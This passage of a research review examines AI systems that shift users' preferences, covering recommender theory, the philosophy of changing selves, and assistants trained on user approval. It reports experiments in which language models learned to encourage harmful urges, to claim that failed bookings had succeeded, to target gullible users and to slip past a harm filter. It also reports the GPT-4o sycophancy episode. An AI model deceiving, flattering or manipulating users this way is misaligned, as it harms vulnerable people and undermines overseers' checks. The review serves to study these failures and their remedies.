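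Faster updating helps, since raising λ to 0.5 with α at 0.1 cuts the user's lag from 30 units to 12. This fits the paper's conclusion that alignment should adapt over time, but the result depends on assuming that some set of values suits current conditions best. Tomašev and colleagues don't offer that assumption as an ethical claim, and they note that resisting what society is doing can be a moral duty.

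### How existing training methods compare

Carroll and colleagues matched most of the eight objectives to methods already in use. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward, while most deployed recommenders are closer to myopic reward. If a designer first learns a person's reward function and then uses it to train a system over long simulated conversations, the result resembles initial reward. Methods that try to correct for people's biases resemble privileged reward.

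The match is inexact, and RLHF for language models appears under two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each word or word fragment is a step, the rater judges the whole sequence after reading it, as in final reward. If each complete answer is a step, training optimizes only for the next answer, as in myopic reward.

The comparison also assumes that the system can infer a person's current self from what it observes, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers all the relevant situations. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Raters often judge conversations they took no part in, which gives the system an incentive to influence the rater rather than the user. When the assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes many people's views at many moments. Carroll and colleagues think this is closest to privileged reward, with a privileged self that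 nobody deliberately chose.

### What philosophers say about changing selves

Philosophers discussed these problems long before recommender systems existed, mostly by asking how people should choose for themselves. Parfit considered judging one's life as a whole, from no particular point in time. According to Carroll and colleagues, he rejected this as a practical possibility because people always evaluate their lives from some moment within them. He also contrasted two theories of what it is rational to do. Under the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to future ones. Under the self-interest theory, they should choose whatever makes their life as a whole go best, including when they currently want something else. The present-aim theory resembles initial reward, recalculated at each new moment. The self-interest theory has no clear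 counterpart among the eight objectives, because it doesn't specify which self decides what is best in the long run.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that the usual method of choosing, which is to predict how much one will like each outcome, doesn't work for some choices. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person values. Becoming a parent can be both. Would-be parents can't know beforehand how much they will value being parents, and by the time they find out, their values will have changed.

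*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) applies this to AI advice. A system may estimate someone's chance of admission to a course or success in a career, but the estimate doesn't settle what it would mean to become the person who lives that life. The paper warns that such estimates can make a radical uncertainty look like an ordinary one. This uncertainty is also a problem for the DR-MDP, which assumes that the reward functions of all the possible selves are known. Carroll and colleagues admit that the assumption is unrealistic but argue that it strengthens their case, because the question of who should judge remains even with complete knowledge.

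Paul's argument also counts against freezing people's preferences. Tomašev and colleagues point out that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values usually change.

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. As a simplified illustration, suppose we give ordinary Bob's ratings a fixed weight of w and converted Bob's a weight of 1 − w. Showing him conspiracy content then scores 100 − 200w per step, and doing nothing scores 110w − 100. Doing nothing scores higher only if w is above about 0.65, so equal weights would favour converting him.

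The answer then depends on where the weights come from. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant advance, but worry that people who reset their weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them. They also doubt that weights and ratings are separate. For example, when ordinary Bob rates his conversion at −100, he may already have taken into account how happy he would be afterwards. Paul, who reviewed the book in 2022, was also unconvinced by the theory.

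AI systems add a difficulty that these theories were not mainly designed to handle. People who weigh up their own future selves are deciding who to become, but a system that does this for them may count the approval of a future self that exists only because the system produced it.

### Endorsement, process or control

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard of optimal behaviour when preferences change. But they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is optimal. Other researchers think a better standard is available if designers consider more than which self's ratings to add up.

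Some answers rely on reflective endorsement. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge itself might have produced that approval, and suggested requiring people to approve both before and after. Converted Bob's case passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's, because ordinary Bob disapproves.

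Diana's nudge could pass this test even though her tired self dislikes it. Pettigrew distinguishes what people value at the moment from their overall view, which also gives weight to what they value at other times. Tired Diana could therefore dislike being nudged now and still approve overall. This makes the test more plausible than one that rules out any nudge a person dislikes in the moment, but the system has to find out her overall view, and she may not have a settled one.

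Kanwal and Tran turn reflective endorsement into a constraint that the person's dissatisfaction with what happened must be below a set level by the end of the period. On its own, this constraint has the same flaw as final reward, because converted Bob is perfectly satisfied. So they combine it with others, including limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

One of those constraints concerns the process of influence and not its result. The beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not, on average, become less accurate:

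expected error at the next step ≤ error now

If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out converting Bob to them, whatever he thinks of it later, and permits an honest attempt to talk him out of them. It is the clearest way to separate his case from Diana's. But it covers only factual errors. Derek could become a miserable poet without believing anything false, and a feed could make someone love sensational clips without showing them anything false.

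*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also focuses on how a change came about. It argues that an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if it reflects well-formed views, but may ignore a change that came from failing to consider the information presented. A designer could give more weight to some of the data to handle legitimate change, and use methods that tolerate noisy feedback to handle random variation. To choose between these methods, the designer would need to know why each person's answers changed, which a record of the answers alone doesn't show.

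Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that when a person's preferences conflict over time, the system should follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. People judge teachers and doctors by their roles in the same way, even though both often change the people they help. Under this standard, Alice's assistant might remind her of her earlier request before placing the order. The proposal doesn't supply a formula, but people may find it easier to agree on what a good assistant would do than on which preferences should count.

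Another approach is to protect the person's control over their own future. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open. Researchers often measure such control by how strongly a person's actions affect which outcomes they can reach. When a system can change preferences, the measure would also have to include which beliefs and preferences the person can still develop, since someone might have access to every video but no longer be able to sit through most of them.

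Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that would rank histories only against others with the same sequence of contexts, and would treat those with different sequences as incomparable. It could rank two ways of serving Bob as he is, but would have no preference between a history in which he converts and one in which he doesn't. It would therefore have no incentive to convert him, though it could still do so by accident. The researchers say it remains unclear how to build such preferences at scale.

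Protecting a user's control also requires a baseline to compare the system against, usually what would happen if the system did nothing. Kanwal and Tran note that this baseline works for limiting manipulation, but not when the person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. In education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

The DR-MDP cannot directly represent some of these concerns. Its reward functions rate events in the world and the system's actions, but not the change from one self to another. Alice's original request was partly about such a change, because she didn't want an assistant that would help her stop caring. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of the changes themselves, so that people could object to how a system changed them even if they liked the result.

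### When the person is a group

The same questions arise when a system serves a whole population. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that a group's preferences can shift because its members change their minds or because its membership changes. People who want similar things may be easier to satisfy, so a system could have an incentive to make them more alike. Carroll and colleagues give an example from a 2013 model of collective choice by Parkes and Procaccia. In that model, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if these actions later make people's preferences unanimous. A vote held at the end would approve of the policy.

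## What happens when assistants learn from their users' approval?

A company that trains an assistant on its users' ratings relies on a similar vote, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Assistants can also affect people in more ways than feeds can, because they write their own answers instead of choosing from items that other people have made. They can flatter, argue, leave out a risk or lie, and they can tailor the wording to one person. Many assistants also keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next.

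Companies have several ways to adapt an assistant to its users. Each could favour answers that change the user.

| Channel | What the company does with it | How changing the user could pay off | How far ahead it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Trains the model to give more answers like those that got a thumbs-up | An answer may get a better rating if it changes what the user believes or wants | One answer, or a whole conversation if training adds up the ratings |
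| Comparisons | Trains the model on which of two answers a person picked | The same, except that the person may be a hired rater and not the user | Usually one answer |
| Conversation logs | Trains the model on what the user wrote next | A user whom the answer has won over complains less | One message |
| A/B tests | Gives two versions to random groups of users and keeps the one with better results | A version that makes people want to come back wins | The length of the test |
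| Memory | Gives the model notes on the user, without retraining it | Notes bring no reward themselves, but they let the model treat users differently | As long as the company keeps the notes |

Only training on whole conversations can teach a model to plan over many turns. But as with recommenders, a company can select a version of an assistant that changes people even if no version plans ahead. Suppose people show an assistant their business plans, and it replies with praise or criticism. Users give criticism a thumbs-up 65% of the time. They give praise a thumbs-up only 60% of the time at first, but they get used to it, and the rate rises by 2 percentage points each time they receive it.

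Users at first approve of criticism 65% of the time and praise 60%, so training on single answers favours criticism. But each praising answer raises approval of the next by two percentage points, so the result of an A/B test depends on its length. If each person rates five answers, criticism gets an average of 3.25 thumbs-up and praise 3.2. If each rates ten, praise gets 6.9 and criticism 6.5. Once the company has switched to praise, training on single answers starts to favour it too, because users approve of praise 66% of the time after receiving it three times.

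### The 2024 experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users, played by a second language model.
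2. The second model rated the answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to give more answers like the first group and fewer like the second.

They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

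| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking | A flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Play down the risks so that the user does it |
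| Politics | Agreement with a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then assumed, more realistically, that only a minority of users in the therapy setting would. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify these users because its notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

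A short calculation shows why the notes matter. Suppose a harmful answer raises the rating by G if the user is susceptible and lowers it by L otherwise, and that a share p of users is susceptible. A model that can't tell users apart gains from harmful answers only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If p is 2%, G would have to be more than 49 times L. But a model that can tell users apart gains no matter how small p is, because it can give harmful answers only to the users who reward them.

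The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up where the two kinds of users differed only in their favourite colour, it learned to target those who liked red. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it could distinguish the users only during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

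An online summary by the same team, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, argues that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share of all users. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data is about Paris. By the same reasoning, a service with many millions of users could supply enough examples of a rare weakness for a model to learn it.

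### Which remedies failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it had little effect on the harmful behaviour. But it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it worked. The tests also missed most of the harm in models trained without the safety data. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, since nothing in the test questions suggested that the user was susceptible.

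They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter they tried worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead raised doubts about the trip, so that the user would give up on booking. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the booking errors.

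In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful. The team's summary suggests that the model extrapolated. If users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, a model may learn to go further in that direction than any example in its training data. Preventing this would be much harder than removing bad examples.

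None of this required longer planning, since the main experiments covered only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attributed to unstable training. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that their users are simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools don't always fail and that harmful actions don't reliably make people happier with a chatbot. They reply that a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers would be enough for training to produce this behavior. The experiments support the claim that training can teach a model to exploit such users if they exist and the model can identify them, but they can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble.

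The experiments also don't show preference shifts, even in simulation. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. For example, a user who believes a false claim about a booking still wants the same trip. The advice setting comes closest to showing a preference shift, because the model affects the user's decision, which in turn affects later ratings.

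### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem soon reached ChatGPT users, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

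OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this change and others had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Adding user ratings to the training signal can make training favor a flattering answer even when the main signal favors a frank one. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores the frank answer at 1.0 and the flattering one at 0.8, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer scores higher once ratings have more than a third of the weight.

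Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of people who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

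The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this fault because they measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If people approve of flattery, both the training and the tests will favour it.

OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, the extra weight helps only if people eventually get tired of flattery.

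ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if 2% were susceptible, that would have been 10 million people. But OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B tests or for how much each change contributed, and no measurements of whether users' beliefs or preferences changed. The account is still good evidence that training on approval can help make a model sycophantic, and that users' first reactions may not reveal the problem.

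### Memory and agreement

OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. In the study, 38 US college students used a chatbot for their normal questions for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about a user, with one student's whole conversation history, and with a short profile that a language model had extracted from that history.

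| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

Profiles had the largest effects, although they contain less information than the full histories. One likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer and the histories did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model is given about the user. DeepMind researchers suspected something similar about their own results on personalized relationship advice.

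Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Llama became 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more when given unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length.

The sizes of the changes are less certain than the table suggests. The statistical model has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the changes strictly describe only the eight of 38 participants who were neither. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups, but with so few participants they could have missed some. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can use a profile without becoming noticeably more agreeable.

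The results were different for political answers. The students rated how closely each explanation of a policy issue matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Conversation history alone made no significant difference, but the match was 0.25 to 0.5 points closer when the model had correctly guessed a student's politics.

All of these measurements are of models. The students never received the advice on personal conflicts, and nobody tested whether two weeks with the chatbot had changed them. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Shomik Jain warns that people who outsource their thinking to a model could end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". The concern is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

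The features are already widely used. According to Jain and colleagues, Google's Gemini can draw on a user's entire web search history, and the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram. An assistant with access to such records may have information about a user's tastes and weaknesses before their first conversation.

### Learning from what users say next

Most users never rate an answer, but many of them react to it in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these messages into training data. Suppose someone asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model says yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the model this complaint and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer if it had known what was coming:

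signal for a word = log(probability given the next message / probability without it)

If a word's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its signal is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

Training on 14,000 real conversations improved the models on most standard tests. The win rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a common benchmark. The method rewards nothing beyond the next message, so it can't teach a model to prepare a user over many turns. It could still favour answers that satisfy people for bad reasons, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward misleading answers. Conversations that end without a reply provide no training signal, even when the user leaves in disgust.

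The method can also personalize a model. In one test, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 interactions and then switched to detailed, professional ones. The model adapted quickly. But the researchers had set this change in preferences, so the model's answers could not have caused or prevented it.

Other recent methods make the same assumption. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains separate add-ons to a model for different styles of help. One tutoring add-on explains things directly, while another asks questions and lets the student reason. After each reply from the student, a small classifier picks the add-on that seems to fit. The simulated students have hidden preferences that the experimenters chose. Real students who always get direct explanations might lose patience with working things out, and the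 classifier would handle this like any other preference, by picking the add-on that fits it.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of what a user wants stays the same across conversations. It records how the model's internal activity changes when a user asks for revisions, averages these changes over all of the user's conversations, and adds the average to the model's activity when the model answers new questions. In tests with 40 simulated users, this made answers fit their preferences better. But old and new conversations count equally, so if someone asked for more caution in ten conversations and then for less in the next ten, the changes could cancel out.

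In all of this work, the assistant's answers depend on users' preferences but don't change them. A test built on this assumption can't distinguish an assistant that adapts to a change in preferences from one that causes it. Suppose a user wants the assistant to agree with them 40% of the time, but it always agrees 5 percentage points more often than they want, because agreement gets good reactions. After each conversation, the user's preference moves a fifth of the way towards the assistant's actual rate of agreement, or 1 point. After 30 conversations, they want agreement 70% of the time. The assistant was 5 points off throughout, so a test of how well it fits the user's current preference would give it the same score at the end as at the start.

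### Selecting the version that people come back to

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chose which model versions to release for the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Hired annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. It used these two predictions only to select training examples, because data on users' behaviour were noisy.

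Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new models on the public for seven days each. Each model learned partly from conversations with earlier ones, so the process was a form of retraining. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

A mental-health chatbot called Ash uses an even more direct method. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, change only the underlying model's written instructions. In each cycle, AI agents search recent conversations for patterns associated with users returning or leaving, then write up to three new sets of instructions. The company tests these on users for about 48 hours. It excludes any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then keeps whichever remaining one most increases the share of users who return the next day.

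Zhu and colleagues estimate that eight cycles increased next-day return by 13.2%. If 30% of users had returned at the start, about 34% would return at the end. Multiplying the measured gains together gives a higher figure, 29.4%, but the estimate corrects for the fact that the version with the best result in a test has usually had some luck as well. Only two of the eight cycles gave a clear result on their own, so selection can accumulate effects that are too small to detect in a single test.

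The cycle of analysis and testing around the chatbot can select instructions that bring users back, even though the chatbot doesn't plan to do this and gets no reward during a conversation. The cycle would tend to keep an instruction that made people feel they couldn't cope without the chatbot, if it passed the safety checks. Copying the most successful learners had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

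Zhu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that people have to return before a chatbot can help them, and that Ash's more engaged users improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. This is a reasonable argument for a new product, though people who are getting better may also find it easier to keep using a chatbot. The sycophancy check is also a safeguard, as long as it catches the kinds of flattery that users reward.

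These tests at Meta and Ash randomly assigned real users to different versions and recorded what they did, so they are evidence about people. They show that a company can make people use a chatbot more by repeatedly choosing between versions. As with the gains from recommenders, they don't show why. People may return because the chatbot has become more useful or because they have come to depend on it.

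Like the feed experiments, these tests can miss a change that affects both groups. By the time Meta tested its eighth public model, many people in both groups could already have spent months talking to earlier ones. If those models had made people more attached to AI characters, Meta could detect the change only by comparing them with a randomly chosen group that had stayed on the original version throughout.

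## Can unwanted shifts be predicted and limited before a system is deployed?

A company that keeps a comparison group on the original version can detect a shift only after it has happened to everyone else. To find out about a shift beforehand, the company has to predict how people will respond to a system they have never used. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to make such predictions for recommender systems from records that platforms already keep.

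### Learning from old logs how tastes move

The method needs logs of each list of items a user saw and the item they picked from it. A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a belief about their current preferences, meaning a probability for each set of preferences they might have. Nobody can check that belief directly, so an assumed choice model, the conditional logit described earlier, converts it into a probability that the user will pick each item on the next list. The designer can then compare these predictions with what the user picked. Training improves the predictions, and to predict well the network has to learn how preferences change, without the designer writing down a rule for it.

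Suppose the next list holds one clip and one news item. The network assigns a 75% chance that the user values the clip 2 units more than the news, and a 25% chance that they value it 2 units less. With β at 1, the first kind of user picks the clip 88% of the time and the second kind 12%, so the predicted chance is 69%. If users with this history pick the clip 69% of the time, that fits the network's belief, but it also fits the belief that every one of them values the clip 0.8 units more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, though it caused little trouble in their tests.

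To predict the effect of a new policy, the designer simulates it:

1. The network reads a user's real history and outputs a belief about their preferences.
2. The new policy picks the next list.
3. The simulation draws a choice at random, using the predicted chances.
4. It adds the list and the choice to the history and starts again.

The prediction is the average over many simulated futures. The old recommender may already have changed today's users, so Carroll and colleagues add a variant that infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, then simulates a different policy from that point. This variant was somewhat less accurate, partly because it recovers only the initial preferences and not the rest of the user state.

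### Distance from a safe shift

The designer still has to decide whether a predicted shift is a problem. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good and bad shifts. They list a few "safe shifts", ways of developing that seem unlikely to be harmful, and flag policies that lead far away from them. They use two. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, preferences develop as they would under a feed of randomly chosen items. The distance of a policy from a safe shift is

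D = Σ E[value of the chosen item to the user − value of the same item under the safe preferences]

where Σ adds up the steps and E is an average over the possible histories.

In the invented feed, a user shown 14 clips in a row clicks on 7.2 of them on average. If the user's taste had stayed at 0.2, the user would have clicked on 2.8, so the distance from the initial preferences is 4.4. If the taste had developed under a random feed of half clips and half news, the user would have clicked on 5.0, so the distance from that safe shift is 2.2.

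The formula counts only the items a user picks, so the distance would be zero if a feed turned someone against a kind of content and then never showed it. The distance can also be negative, so a feed that bored people with what it showed them would score as safer than the safe baseline.

A designer can also subtract the distances from the reward during training. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of three ratings of the same items, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under the random feed. In DR-MDP terms, the sum combines real-time, initial and natural-shift reward.

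### Results with simulated users

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are near 270 degrees, which makes them easiest to serve, and consistency has a weaker peak at 80 degrees. As in a model from economics, users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each.

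These peaks explain why the random feed moved most users towards 80 degrees and the two engagement-seeking systems pushed them towards 270. The table gives total ratings of the items users picked, calculated with the true preferences.

| Policy | Rated by current preferences (engagement) | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
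| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The myopic system's sum is 40% below the penalized reinforcement learner's, and the unpenalized reinforcement learner's is 35% below the myopic system's. The penalized systems trained on this same sum, so their high scores are evidence that the training works, but not that the sum measures what matters. Carroll and colleagues describe the lost engagement as slight, but the penalty cut the reinforcement learner's engagement by 30%. Compared with the myopic system, the loss is about 8%, which a company might find more acceptable.

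These policies were trained on the true simulated users, which no real designer could do. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model instead, the penalized policy still scored 15.52 with real preferences and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model also ranked the policies correctly, but it badly underestimated the worst shift. For the unpenalized reinforcement learner in the table, the estimated distance from the random feed was 3.5, while the true distance was 8.6. A platform that approved any policy with an estimated distance below 5 would have approved this one. The model probably underestimated the shift because the policy takes users into situations that are rare in the logs.

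The test with a wrong choice model was fairly easy. Carroll and colleagues kept the logit formula but gave the method incorrect values of β for different parts of the circle. Its estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, and got worse when the errors were larger. They didn't test a choice model of the wrong form, such as one that assumes people pick what they value when they click on impulse. The network also correctly predicted how preferences would develop under the random feed, a policy it hadn't been trained on, but this test was fairly easy too because half of its training data came from a system that showed random lists 80% of the time.

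### What researchers have tried since

There doesn't seem to be a published test of the full method on live users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, looks for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content while users' interests change. These policies did better than the alternatives on both measures, but they were tested in a simulation, and only its starting point came from real movie data.

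Other work uses real logs for a different purpose. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) infers changing preferences from people's records, and its estimates track changes in, for example, the categories of books they choose. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* notes that this research mainly concerns shifts with outside causes. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift in Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing in order to rank products better. In each period, the typical user reviewed only products they had not reviewed before. The paper treats this as a sign of evolving preferences, but someone who has just bought a kettle will rarely buy the same one next month, even if their taste hasn't changed. Where tastes did change, the reviews alone can't show how much Amazon's recommendations contributed.

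A platform could test part of Carroll and colleagues' method with a small experiment. It could predict what users would choose under a new policy, try the policy on a random group of them, and compare the predictions with the group's actual choices. Accurate predictions would be some evidence for the inferred preferences, though the ambiguity in the choice model would remain.

### Removing the reward for changing people

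Carroll and colleagues predict a shift and then penalize it. Another approach is to ensure that the system gains nothing by causing one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the environment "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate part. To exclude the others, the designer calculates the reward an action would produce if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action.

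They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the short path whatever it does, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

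Suppose the system in the invented feed values every future clip at the user's present click rate of 0.2. News then earns more over any number of items, so the incentive that appeared at 14 items disappears.

To use the method, a designer must know which variables are delicate and how they would change by default. To define that default, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the state normally changes, or holding the state at its present value. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the necessary effects, because the objective combines the consequences of one action with the preferences that would have followed another. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions.

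Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

Preferences still drifted under every method, because these simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. Even random recommendations had some effect. Path-specific objectives remove the system's incentive to change people, but its recommendations can still change them as a side effect. In the invented feed, a user who starts with a click rate of 0.55 on clips would still drift towards 0.9, as under the myopic system. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the content someone finds most interesting might also radicalize them. The method is safe only if influence the system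 isn't aiming for is unlikely to do harm, which they consider hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would apply to such a shift whatever caused it, but it would also apply to harmless shifts.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit where Carroll and colleagues use a penalty. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between people's average preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. A policy is acceptable only if

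Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a cap. Suppose the baseline for the invented feed is news only and the cap is 0.1. The first clip creates a gap of 0.07. A second would widen it to 0.133, so the feed has to show news until the gap has shrunk enough for another clip to stay within the cap. In the long run, the feed could show about one clip in every 12 items.

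Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a system could reach the cap in one step. The budget also allows a small, lasting gap to count for more than a large, brief one. A lasting gap of 0.05 exhausts a budget of 5 after 100 steps, while a gap of 0.5 that disappears after five steps uses only half of it. That may suit someone who worries most about permanent changes, but a large, brief shift can also do harm.

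A more serious weakness is that the formula compares only averages. If a feed pushed half its users to the political left and half to the right by the same amount, the average would not change and Δ would be zero. Comparing the full distribution of preferences under the two policies would reveal the shift.

The designer has to estimate preferences under both the system and the baseline, so this approach needs everything that Carroll and colleagues' method needs. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the distance measure or either limit, and report no experiment.

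### A recommender that discourages long sessions

The paired recommender that Livella and colleagues simulated in 2026 needs much less information because it doesn't estimate preferences or use a baseline. One module gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when they reject it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. In the final design, both modules learn from every interaction.

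The simulated users combine habit with planning, in proportions that vary from user to user. With a recommender built only for engagement, users for whom most content was highly addictive usually developed addiction-like behaviour. Adding the second module without joint training reduced this, but many users eventually left the platform. Joint training made moderate use more stable, and this result held with 16 content types as well as with 4.

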